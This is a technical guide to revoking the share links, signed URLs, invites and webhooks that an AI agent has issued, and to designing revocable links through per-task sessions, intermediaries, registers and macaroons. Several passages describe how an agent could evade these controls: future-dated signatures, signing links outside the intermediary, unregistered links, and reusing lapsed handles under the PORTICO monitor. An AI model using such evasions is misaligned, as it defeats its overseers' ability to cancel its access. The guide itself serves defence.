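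Reads and uploads through a signed URL appear in Cloud Audit Logs only if Data Access logs are on for Cloud Storage. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the ordinary Logs Viewer role can't read these entries where Google normally stores them. An investigator with that role could see no entries and wrongly conclude that nobody used the link. Cloud Storage's separate usage logs can include the full URL with every query parameter, according to Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs*, so an administrator should treat them as a possible source of working links.

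### Listing and cancelling recorded capabilities

For most recorded capabilities, one request lists the entries and another deletes them. The paths below leave out each service's base address.

| Capability | Request that lists it | Request that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive link | GET files/{file ID}/permissions | DELETE files/{file ID}/permissions/{permission ID} |
| OneDrive or SharePoint link | GET drives/{drive ID}/items/{item ID}/permissions | DELETE drives/{drive ID}/items/{item ID}/permissions/{permission ID} |
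| Dropbox link | POST sharing/list_shared_links | POST sharing/revoke_shared_link |
| Box link | GET files/{file ID}?fields=shared_link | PUT files/{file ID}, with shared_link set to null |
| Discord invite | GET guilds/{server ID}/invites | DELETE invites/{code} |
| Discord webhook | GET guilds/{server ID}/webhooks | DELETE webhooks/{webhook ID} |
| GitHub repository webhook | GET repos/{owner}/{repository}/hooks | DELETE repos/{owner}/{repository}/hooks/{webhook ID} |
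| Stripe endpoint | GET v1/webhook_endpoints | DELETE v1/webhook_endpoints/{endpoint ID} |
| A2A callback address | GET tasks/{task ID}/pushNotificationConfigs | DELETE tasks/{task ID}/pushNotificationConfigs/{settings ID} |

For a Slack incoming webhook, the administrator has to use the settings of the app that owns it instead.

The requests for Drive, OneDrive, SharePoint and Box each cover one file, so a clean-up script first needs a list of files to check. On Google Drive, a file search for `visibility = 'anyoneWithLink'` finds the openly shared files visible to an account. But Drive's "anyone" permission doesn't include its creator's identity, so the search can't separate the agent's links from everyone else's.

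The audit log can help with that. Drive records a change_document_visibility event, which appears in Forcepoint's *Google Drive Events*, a list for users of its security software. Google's *Drive Audit Activity Events* gives the value people_with_link for a file that anyone with the link can open. An administrator can request the events like this and then filter them by the account that made the change:

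```
GET https://admin.googleapis.com/admin/reports/v1/activity/users/all/
    applications/drive?eventName=change_document_visibility
```

Google says the same log shows outside readers as anonymous unless somebody explicitly shared the file with them. The administrator can therefore learn that a stranger opened the draft, but not who it was.

SharePoint and OneDrive log an AnonymousLinkCreated event when someone creates an anonymous link and an AnonymousLinkUsed event when someone uses one. The ObjectId field identifies the file. Microsoft records the use of a "specific people" link as an ordinary FileAccessed event, so a search for anonymous-link events alone will miss it. After the clean-up, the administrator can look for AnonymousLinkRemoved, which O365Reports lists as the event for removing an anonymous link.

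An audit search may not go back far enough to find every link. The script in Petri's *Tracking Anonymous Access to SharePoint and OneDrive Documents* requests at most 1,000 records and covers 90 days, which was the maximum for one common licence when the script was written. An agent that has worked for a year could have created many links before that period. The current permissions on its files are therefore better for finding links that still work, while the audit log is more useful for finding out who created a link and whether anybody used it.

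### What the agent's own record adds

Most agents keep a record of their tool calls, including the instructions sent to each tool and the result. This can show things that a provider's log doesn't, such as a signed link that nobody has used yet, the intended recipient, and the reason for sharing. The record may also be the only place where the administrator can get a complete copy of the link for testing.

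The signature parameters are easy to search for. AWS publishes this pattern so that companies can hide signatures in their logs, but it also finds them in a transcript:

```
X-Amz-Signature=[a-f0-9]{64}
```

Searches for X-Goog-Signature, sig= and hooks.slack.com/services should find many Google links, Azure links and Slack webhooks. The administrator should save the results somewhere private because they contain working links.

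The tool record becomes much less useful when the agent writes and runs its own code. Suppose the agent runs a script that signs links to 200 files and emails them to 200 customers. The record may show only that the agent ran the script and that the script printed "done". The links exist in the emails and perhaps in the script's memory, but not in the transcript.

The script can still help if the administrator has a copy. In Python, the usual function names are generate_presigned_url for S3, generate_blob_sas for an Azure blob and generate_signed_url for Google. The surrounding code can show which credential signed the links, which files they cover and when they expire. But the script may read its list of files from a source that has since changed, or use another library to sign the links. The agent may also have deleted the script, or passed the work to a sub-agent with a separate record.

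The agent's record can therefore prove that a link existed but not that every link was recorded. If the agent could run code with access to a signing key, the administrator should assume that unrecorded links exist and revoke the key.

Even a product's official record may be spread over several places. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, its AI assistant, refers to the files that Copilot accessed, but the administrator has to search separately for the text of the user's prompt. In Azure, whoever signs a user delegation SAS can connect such records by adding a correlation ID, a random identifier that appears in both the issuer's own log and the storage log. The issuer has to add it before sending the link.

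### Testing a cancelled link

A link may still work in some places after a deletion request succeeds. To check, the administrator should open the complete link in a private browser window, signed out of company accounts and off the company network. Otherwise the file might open because of the administrator's own access, or be blocked by a firewall rule that doesn't affect outsiders.

A test of whether a link still works has to use the method the link permits, such as an upload for an upload link. Because changes can spread unevenly, testing several times over 15 minutes is better than relying on one refusal.

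The administrator may know that signed links exist without having a copy of any to test. For S3, one option is to sign a test link with the same credential before revoking access. If the administrator then denies the whole session or deactivates the key, the test link should fail along with the others. If the remedy covers only one file, the test link must point to that file.

Nobody should paste the link into a public URL scanner to see whether it works, because the scanner may publish it.

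### Who may already have a copy

People and systems other than the intended recipient may have the link. A colleague may have forwarded it, and the chat service has the message that contained it. Some company networks use a proxy that inspects encrypted web traffic, and AWS warns that such proxies often log full URLs. The link may also be in a public scanner's archive.

Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, measured what people can find in such public collections. Between January and April 2025 they gathered 6,094,475 URLs from three security scanning services (URLScan.io, VirusTotal and Hybrid Analysis), the Wayback Machine's web archive, and sites where people paste text and code. Their software then reduced the collection in stages:

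1. It removed files such as fonts and stylesheets, then selected addresses that contained terms such as "token" or "invoice", or that had a long or complicated structure. This left 832,714 URLs.
2. It requested each address and discarded those that failed or showed a message such as "access denied". This left 149,450.
3. It opened the remaining pages in an automated browser and extracted their text, form fields and hidden data, including text in images where necessary.
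4. It compared this material with 402 terms associated with sensitive data, checked the context, and flagged 12,331 potential exposures.

The flagged material included invite links, chat tokens and webhook URLs from services such as Discord and Slack. It also included 26 live password reset links and 83 API keys.

The researchers checked a small random sample from each category by hand. The false-positive rate is the share of the sample that was not sensitive, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for that rate.

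| Category | False positives in the sample | Rate | Probable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and tokens | 3 of 30 | 10% | 3.5–26% |
| Document access | 4 of 32 | 13% | 5–29% |
| Social platforms and messaging | 5 of 34 | 15% | 7–30% |
| E-signature credentials | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0–24% |
| Four other categories | 4 of 30 to 33 in each | 12–13% | 5–29% |

Most of the flagged items therefore exposed something sensitive, but not always a bearer capability, because the researchers also counted email addresses, invoice numbers and other identifiers. They give no separate total for invite links or webhook URLs, so the study shows that these leak but not how often.

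The 12,331 items make up 0.2% of the collection. This isn't an estimate for the whole web, because the researchers deliberately searched for risky sites and keywords. URLScan.io supplied 63.5% of the flagged items, mostly because it supplied over 90% of all the URLs. The researchers flagged about 0.14% of its URLs, compared with 1.1% of VirusTotal's and 2.2% of those from paste sites.

The method probably also missed many working S3 presigned URLs. The software first tested each address with a HEAD request, which retrieves information about a file without downloading it. An S3 signature covers the request method, so a link signed for GET normally fails that test even though it works in a browser.

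The researchers revisited 2,000 randomly chosen URLs they had flagged. After 75 days, 762 of them, or 38%, could still be opened without a login. An administrator who finds an agent's share link in a public collection should therefore cancel the link before asking the site to remove it, since removal doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that companies watch public collections for their own domains and set their security tools not to submit sensitive links.

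Strangers could once find some share links by guessing. *Gone in Six Characters* (Georgiev and Shmatikov, 2016) examined short links, such as those that Microsoft's OneDrive then offered through the link-shortening company Bitly. The researchers tried 100 million random six-character codes, and 42% of them matched existing short links. These included 19,524 links to OneDrive or its predecessor, SkyDrive.

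One short link could expose other files besides its own, because OneDrive's full addresses had a predictable structure. Starting from 2,130 working OneDrive links, the researchers found 227,276 publicly accessible files. About 7% of the OneDrive accounts they examined had a folder that anyone could write to, so an attacker could have planted malicious files that would synchronise to the owner's computer.

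Google lengthened its new short map links to 11 or 12 characters within a week of the report. Microsoft said short links were working as designed. It removed the option to create them in March 2016, but said the change was unrelated. Existing links still worked when the study came out. Random strings of the length W3C now recommends make this kind of guessing impractical, so a current investigation should concentrate on leaked copies.

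### The reporting agent from 09:30

Suppose the agent signed the client's S3 link in a role session that began at 09:00, the auditor has a user delegation SAS, and link-signer signed the supplier's upload link. The agent owns the draft in its own Google account, and its webhook is on a GitHub repository. If the administrator suspects misuse, the morning could go as follows:

| Time | Action | Caution |
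|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Stop the agent's process and scheduled runs. Turn on any missing logs and save the agent's transcript. | The links still work. |
| 09:33 | Remove the agent's right to assume its AWS role and to impersonate link-signer. Disable its Entra identity, revoke its OAuth tokens and change its Google password. | Keep the Google account active, because it can remove the draft's share link. |
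| 09:36 | Deny AWS sessions that began before 09:36. | This also interrupts other programs that share the role. |
| 09:38 | Remove the agent's Azure roles that give access to sales-data. | The change may take 10 minutes or so. Revoke the delegation keys too if the agent may get its roles back. |
| 09:40 | Remove link-signer's write access to the Google bucket. | This breaks its other upload links to that bucket, and may not stop an upload already under way. |
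| 09:43 | List the agent's share links, invites and webhooks, and search its transcript for others. | Save the entries before deleting them. |
| 09:50 | Remove the draft's "anyone" permission, cancel the chat invite and delete the webhook. Remove the signing secret from the dashboard. | Check who has already joined the workspace. |
| 10:00 | Test every known link from outside, and repeat the tests until 10:15. | Copy the supplier's file before testing the upload link. |
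| 10:15 | Search the logs for use since each link's creation. | S3 access log entries can arrive hours late, so repeat the search the next day. |

The client's link would have expired at 10:00 anyway, so a failed test at 10:00 doesn't prove that the deny policy worked. The administrator should also test that link at about 09:45. Once the tests fail as they should, an employee can issue new links to the client, auditor and supplier with a different credential, and set up a new webhook with a new secret if the company still needs the dashboard.

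If the client or a stranger downloaded the report at 09:25, cancelling the link doesn't remove the copy from their computer. The administrator also can't recall notices that GitHub has already sent, or take back messages that a new workspace member has already read. If somebody used the upload link to replace the supplier's file, the company needs a backup or an older stored version to recover the original.

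If the logs were off before 09:30, the administrator may never find out whether anybody used the links. The company then has to assume that somebody did when it decides whom to warn and which exposed passwords to change.

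## How can links be issued so that they can be cancelled with the agent?

The clean-up that began at 09:30 took most of an hour, largely because nobody had planned for it when the agent issued its links. For example, the agent shared a role with other programs, and its signed links left no record. A company can avoid both problems if it accepts some loss of speed or convenience.

### A separate session or key for each task

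Suppose the company numbers its agents' tasks, and this week's sales report is task 417. A small program, the dispatcher, assumes the AWS role once for each task, names the session report-417, and gives the agent only that session's credentials. If something goes wrong, the administrator can add a statement to the role that denies this one session:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "s3:*",
"Resource": "*",
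"Condition": {"StringLike": {"aws:userid": "*:report-417"}}
```

Every S3 link from task 417 then stops working, while other programs that use the role carry on. The usual session revocation would have interrupted those programs too. The dispatcher has to choose the session name, because an agent that can assume the role itself could start another session under a different name.

The dispatcher can also limit the session to the files that the task needs. AWS notes that a temporary credential can be as narrow as one operation on one file. But each credential requires a call to AWS's token service, which limits how many calls a customer can make and can itself fail. Giving each of a task's 200 links its own session would take 200 calls, instead of one for a shared session. One session per task seems a reasonable compromise, since an administrator will usually want to cancel all of a task's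 links together.

The main drawback is that the links also expire with the session, which lasts at most 12 hours for an assumed role, and the client was promised a week. A separate IAM user for task 417, with a permanent key, could sign week-long links, but somebody must remember to delete the key, and until then anyone who copies it can sign more links.

On Azure, each task can have its own Entra identity, so that removing that identity's roles doesn't affect other agents' links. On Google Cloud, each agent can have its own signing account. Azure allows too few stored access policies, and Cloud CDN too few keys, to separate more than a handful of agents.

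None of this cancels a document share link, which doesn't depend on the agent's credential. Giving each agent a separate account still helps, because the audit log will then show which agent created the link.

### Short lifetimes on S3

A short-lived link needs no clean-up if the administrator can afford to wait. The company shouldn't rely on the agent to choose a short expiry, but S3 can enforce one through s3:signatureAge, a policy condition that compares the signing date in a link with the time of the request. This policy, adapted from one that AWS publishes, sets a limit of 15 minutes, or 900,000 milliseconds:

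```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "RefuseOldLinks",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Condition": {
      "NumericGreaterThan": {"s3:signatureAge": "900000"}
    },
    "Resource": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*"
  }]
}
```

If the agent signs a link at 09:20 and sets it to last seven days, S3 refuses it after 09:35. The condition can only shorten a link's life. A company can use a service control policy to apply the rule to all its AWS accounts at once, except the one that manages the others. To cover requests from that account too, it can put the rule in the bucket's own policy.

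One limitation AWS describes is that the rule calculates a link's age from the date the signer wrote, so an agent can evade it by dating links in the future. With a permanent key, a script could sign 672 links, each dated 15 minutes after the one before, that together give uninterrupted access for a week. If the script used temporary credentials from a one-hour session, none of the links would work after the hour ended. The age limit therefore works best with temporary credentials.

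AWS also advises against a limit below 60 seconds, because slow networks and inaccurate clocks would cause S3 to reject valid requests. Redshift Spectrum, an AWS service that runs database queries on files in S3, may need a longer limit. AWS tested it with 16 minutes and warns that shorter limits may disrupt it.

A company can exempt a role that needs links that last longer by giving it a tag that the policy checks for. Anyone who can change tags can grant the exemption, so the agent must not have permission to change them.

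### Refusing signatures in web addresses

Another condition, s3:authType, can block presigned URLs altogether. It checks whether a request's signature is in a header, the URL or an upload form. If a policy denies all requests from the agent's role except those signed in a header, the agent's software can still read and write files directly, but nobody can open a link that it signed.

Most software that runs unattended never needs signatures in URLs, so the rule often causes little disruption when it applies only to an agent's role. If it applies to everyone, it stops people from uploading or downloading through the S3 web console. As a bucket policy, it also blocks copying between regions unless the administrator adds an exception for requests that AWS services make on a customer's behalf.

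The rule doesn't stop every way of passing on access. The agent could send somebody the details of a request and its header signature, which a program could submit but an ordinary browser link couldn't. Such a signature works only for a short period, whose length AWS controls and doesn't publish. The agent could also send its whole credential or a copy of the file.

### Can agents and people keep up with short deadlines?

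A short-lived link may expire before its intended recipient uses it. ContractBench tests how well agents handle presigned URLs, tokens and similar objects. Wang and colleagues ran 38 models three times on each of its 33 tasks. A run failed if the model used an object too late or altered it along the way, among other errors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of 99 runs (77.8%).

That score understates how well agents handled links, because many of the tasks are about other things, such as locks shared between servers. On the two tasks about presigned URLs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 passed every run. GPT-5.1 failed all three runs of the download task and two of the three runs of the task on keeping the link intact. The older GPT-5 had passed all six, so a newer model isn't automatically safer here.

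The deadlines were also much shorter than 15 minutes. In one example, an agent receives three links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent succeeds if it starts with the link that expires first, but can fail if it uses the links in the order they arrived. A 15-minute limit should rarely cause failures for an agent that uses its links straight away.

Late use was nevertheless the most common failure among the strongest models, and hints didn't help much. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 retry nine tasks that it had failed by using something after it expired, it passed two without a hint and two with a correct hint. The models also had trouble with long links, and none could reproduce an 8,192-byte URL from earlier in a conversation. S3 links signed in a role session are long too, though normally much shorter than that.

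These models are no longer the newest, and nobody appears to have published scores for their successors on ContractBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, lists ContractBench so that others can rerun it, but gives no scores.

People are probably a bigger obstacle to short-lived links than agents are. If a client is sent a 15-minute link to the report at 09:20 but doesn't read email until after lunch, the link will have expired. A short lifetime doesn't guarantee safety either. Tennison gives the example of a 15-minute password reset link, which a determined attacker who intercepts the email could still use in time.

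Frequent expiry can increase the risk. Meijer, commenting on an early W3C draft, objected to its advice that capability URLs should expire, because if a link grants very little, making its holder authenticate again with a more powerful credential may be more dangerous than leaving the link valid. The objection applies to agents too. If the client needs access for a week and each link lasts 15 minutes, something must be able to sign new links all week, and it shouldn't be the agent.

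### A link to an intermediary

The company can instead send the client a long-lived address on its own server, and the server checks a record each time somebody opens that address. The idea goes back to research on operating systems in which programs hold capabilities. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, described how to make them revocable. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, used the technique to rebut the "Irrevocability Myth", the belief that nobody can revoke access once a capability has been handed over.

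Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use Carol, where all three are programs. Alice creates a forwarder, which passes messages to Carol, and gives Bob a reference to the forwarder instead of a direct reference to Carol. Alice keeps a separate control that switches the forwarder off. When she switches it off, Bob loses access, and so does every program that has a copy of his reference, because all the copies lead through the same forwarder. This cascading revocation doesn't require a list of the programs that hold copies.

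For the client's report, the intermediary plays the part of the forwarder:

1. At 09:20 the agent asks the intermediary to share weekly.pdf with the client until 7 December. The intermediary checks that the agent may do this, stores a record, and returns an address on links.example.com that ends in a long random string.
2. The client opens the address at 11:00.
3. The intermediary finds the record and checks that it is active and hasn't expired, and that nobody has revoked task 417.
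4. It signs an S3 URL with its own role, valid for 60 seconds, and redirects the client's browser there.
5. The browser downloads the file from S3.

If the administrator marks task 417 as revoked at 09:30, the client gets an error at 11:00. Somebody who opened the address just before 09:30 may still have a working S3 URL for a few seconds. The delay is longer if the intermediary keeps copies of its records in memory to save time:

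longest delay = maximum age of a copied record + life of the S3 URL

With 30-second copies and 60-second URLs, a new download could start up to 90 seconds after the revocation.

Alternatively, the intermediary can fetch the file and pass it on, so that the client never receives an S3 URL. This removes the 60-second window, but the company's server has to transfer the whole file, and AWS gives avoiding that load as one of the main reasons to use presigned URLs. Redirection is therefore better for large files and relaying for small, sensitive ones.

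Relaying is the only safe choice when the underlying link lasts a long time. Redirecting a browser to an open Google Drive link or a chat invite would reveal the real address, which the holder could still use after the administrator disabled the intermediary's link.

Webhooks can also go through an intermediary. The monitoring script would post its alerts to the company's server, the only place the Slack address is stored. For GitHub's notices, the agent would register the company's server as the destination, and the server would forward them to the dashboard. The administrator could then cut off the dashboard without finding the subscription on GitHub, though GitHub would keep sending notices to the company until somebody deleted the subscription.

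### What can go wrong with an intermediary

If the agent can still sign links itself, it can bypass the intermediary, and instructing it not to isn't enough. On S3, the administrator can use the s3:authType condition key to deny the agent's role any request whose signature is carried in the URL, and exempt the intermediary's role. The agent can then still read the files it needs, but only the intermediary can issue presigned URLs that work.

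The intermediary is also an attractive target for attackers, because its role can read every file that any agent shares. If the server fails, all of its links stop working. The company could let the server keep serving files when it can't reach its records, but it might then accept links that the administrator had just cancelled, so it is better to refuse requests for important files.

Tennison offers further advice that applies to the intermediary's addresses:

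- Create a different address for each recipient, even if all of them open the same file. The administrator can then cancel a leaked one without cutting off everyone else.
- Answer requests for an expired link with the HTTP status 410 ("Gone") or 404 ("Not Found"). To use 410, the server has to remember old addresses, which also prevents it from assigning one to a different file later.
- Don't let the act of opening a link change anything. This matters for single-use links, because a mail scanner that opens the address could use it up before the client sees it. A page with a download button avoids the problem.
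- Don't pass the address through a link shortener that makes it easier to guess.

Tennison also discusses putting the secret after a # sign. Browsers don't include that part of an address in the Referer header, so other sites don't learn it that way. But browsers also don't send it in the request to the server, so the intermediary can't simply redirect the visitor. It has to return a page with a script that reads the secret and submits it, and any other script on that page could read it too.

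### Permissions that lapse when a subtask ends

An intermediary can control the agent's own access in a similar way. Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents short handles in place of full URLs. In one of their examples, a link's query string has 256 characters but the tool accepts at most 200, so the agent would send a truncated link. If the server stores the link and the agent submits a handle such as @HANDLE:url_1, the agent has no long string to damage.

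*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents in which handles also expire when the work that justified them is finished. A monitor sits between the agent and its tools. Before the task starts, somebody writes a contract that lists the files the agent can use from the beginning, the extra ones it can request, and the events that end each extra permission.

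Suppose the agent is changing one program file and finds that it must edit a second. It asks for access, and the monitor checks the contract and issues a handle. The agent edits the second file through the handle, and the monitor runs the tests. When they pass, the monitor cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of available actions. If the agent submits the old handle again, the monitor refuses it before taking any action. The agent can't keep or regain access just by writing that it still needs it, because the monitor accepts only trusted events as grounds for access, such as a test it ran itself or a person's approval.

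Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never withdrew them. Both completed the work in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the comparison version allowed all 10. In six further cases with a live model, covering file changes, version control and network requests, the old handles had no effect under PORTICO but worked every time under the comparison version.

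Such a clean split is expected when only one of the two systems has a revocation step. The ten runs also repeated the same few episodes, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't treat them as independent samples. The result shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

On one set of coding tasks, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a simple list of permitted tools and files. In a smaller test on real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 with a version of it that never withdrew permissions. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to ask again. Each grant also takes the agent one extra step. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, and a check with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 covered only three tasks.

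PORTICO's guarantee depends on every tool call going through the monitor, which can't block network connections that the agent opens some other way. A copied handle is useless outside the monitor, but if the agent uses a valid handle to sign an S3 URL, the URL keeps working after the handle lapses. PORTICO could stop the agent from signing more links once the report is finished. Cancelling links already sent would still require one of the other methods.

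### A register of everything the agent issues

An intermediary keeps a record of its own links, but an agent may also create share links, invites and webhooks directly with other services. A register can cover all of them if the software that creates them writes an entry before it releases anything. For the sales team's draft, the entry might look like this:

```
task:        417, report-agent
service:     Google Drive
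resource:    file ID of the draft
access:      anyone with the link, read only
recipient:   sales team
review on:   2026-12-07
take over:   sales analyst
to cancel:   delete permission <permission ID>
status:      released
```

The software should write a "pending" entry before it creates the link. Otherwise, a crash between creating the link and recording it would leave a link with no entry. Once the link exists, the software should add the permission ID to the entry and only then give the link to the agent. After a crash, the administrator can use the pending entry to find which file to check. Sometimes no link will exist, but checking does no harm. For a signed URL, the software can compute the signature, record it and then release the link.

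The register shouldn't store working links. For an Azure SAS, it can store just the hash of the signature instead, which an administrator can look up in Azure's storage log. But nobody can use the hash to test whether a cancelled link still works, so a company that wants to run such tests has to keep the complete links in a separate, better protected place.

Recording each link in the register adds a small delay, and the agent can't issue links while the register is unavailable. A more serious weakness is that an agent with a signing key or an unrestricted token can create links that never appear in the register. The software that writes the register should therefore hold the key, and the agent should have to request links from that software.

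A register makes the clean-up faster, because a script can work through the entries for task 417 and send each service the right request. It doesn't cancel anything by itself, so it can't help where a service offers no way to cancel a link.

### Limits on who can use a link

Cancelling a link quickly matters less if most people who get a copy can't use it. One way to ensure this is to limit the network from which the link works. When the dispatcher starts the session for task 417, it can attach a policy that allows downloads only from the client's office IP addresses, so that anyone who tries the link from elsewhere gets an error.

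The client would get the same error at home or on a phone. People in an office often reach S3 from one shared address, so the limit would also let the client's colleagues and visitors use the link. The limit works better between servers with fixed addresses than between people.

Naming the recipient is more precise. Azure's user-bound SAS, described earlier, does this, and so does sharing a document with a particular account. Between two programs, a private key can identify the recipient. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens that name the agent allowed to use them. The agent proves its identity by using its key to sign a random string sent by the service. The key stays in a separate program that the language model can't read, so it can't leak through a transcript.

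In macaroons, the token format that Birgisson and colleagues at Google published in 2014, the conditions that narrow a token are called caveats, and a chain of HMACs protects them:

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "token 417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = weekly.pdf")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "task 417 is active")
```

The token contains the three texts and the last result, s2. The service has the root key, so it can recompute the chain and check that each caveat is true. Before passing the token to a sub-agent, the agent can add the caveat "before 12:00" by using s2 as the key for one more HMAC. The sub-agent can't remove that caveat, because it would need s2 and has only the new result.

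The second caveat makes the token revocable. When the administrator ends task 417, the service refuses the token and every narrower copy of it, including copies that nobody recorded. A draft standard from the W3C community group CCG gives an example of the same approach. Alyssa lets her roommate drive a car, but adds a caveat that allows her to withdraw permission if they stop living together.

A caveat can also require the holder to get a second token from a different service, which issues it only if the task is still active. The holder must then present both tokens. If the second token lasts 60 seconds, revocation takes at most 60 seconds. The service that stores the files doesn't need access to the company's task records.

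The drawback is that somebody has to check the caveat. A macaroon whose only conditions are a file and a date is no easier to revoke than a presigned URL. S3, Azure Storage and Google Cloud Storage don't accept macaroons as links to their files, so a company that wants to use macaroons there still needs an intermediary.

### Speed, delay and dependence on a central service

| Design | How soon links stop after revocation | Delay when somebody opens a link | What must be running |
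|---|---|---|---|
| Separate S3 session for each task | Within minutes | None | AWS's token service, when the task starts |
| 15-minute limit on S3 signatures | Within 15 minutes, with no action needed, if the signer used the true date | None | Nothing extra |
| Intermediary that relays the file | At the next request, or when copied records expire | A lookup, and the file takes a longer route | The intermediary, at every use |
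| Intermediary that redirects to a 60-second URL | Up to 60 seconds, plus the age of copied records | A lookup and a redirect | The intermediary, at every use |
| Register | As soon as each service acts on the request to cancel | None | The register, when the agent issues a link |
| Network limit | No sooner than without it | None | Nothing extra |
| Macaroon with a "task is active" caveat | At the next check of the task | A lookup | The service that records active tasks |

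Checking a record at each use makes revocation faster but adds a network step. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases, though they don't measure it. A fraction of a second hardly matters when a person downloads a report, but it could when a program reads thousands of small files, and a short session may then be the better choice.

Dependence on one central service is a more serious concern, because an intermediary's failure affects every link. A company could reduce the risk by using an intermediary only for links that must last longer than a few hours. To pass a file to another program, an agent can use an S3 URL signed in the task's own session. This URL requires no further action by the company and soon expires anyway.

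An intermediary is most useful for long-lived links, because the administrator can keep them when the company retires an agent and cancel them when an attacker takes it over. To keep the client's link, the administrator transfers its record to the sales analyst, which isn't possible with an ordinary presigned URL. The same address then works until 7 December.

### Issuing the six links again

With these designs, the reporting agent could do the same work on 7 December and leave much less to clean up. It would give the client an address at the intermediary, give the auditor a user-bound SAS, and share the draft with the sales team by name. For the designer, it would request a chat invitation addressed to one person, or a single-use invite that lasts a day if the service doesn't offer that.

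For the supplier's upload, the intermediary should sign a short-lived URL for a plain upload, because a URL that opens a resumable session would leave the supplier with a second address that works for a week. The dashboard's notices would go through the company's server, which would have the only copy of GitHub's signing secret.

The company should test revocation before relying on the new arrangements. An administrator can have a test agent issue one link of each kind, then revoke the agent's task and try every link from outside the company. If a link still opens after the time the design allows, the agent probably has a credential that lets it bypass the new arrangements.
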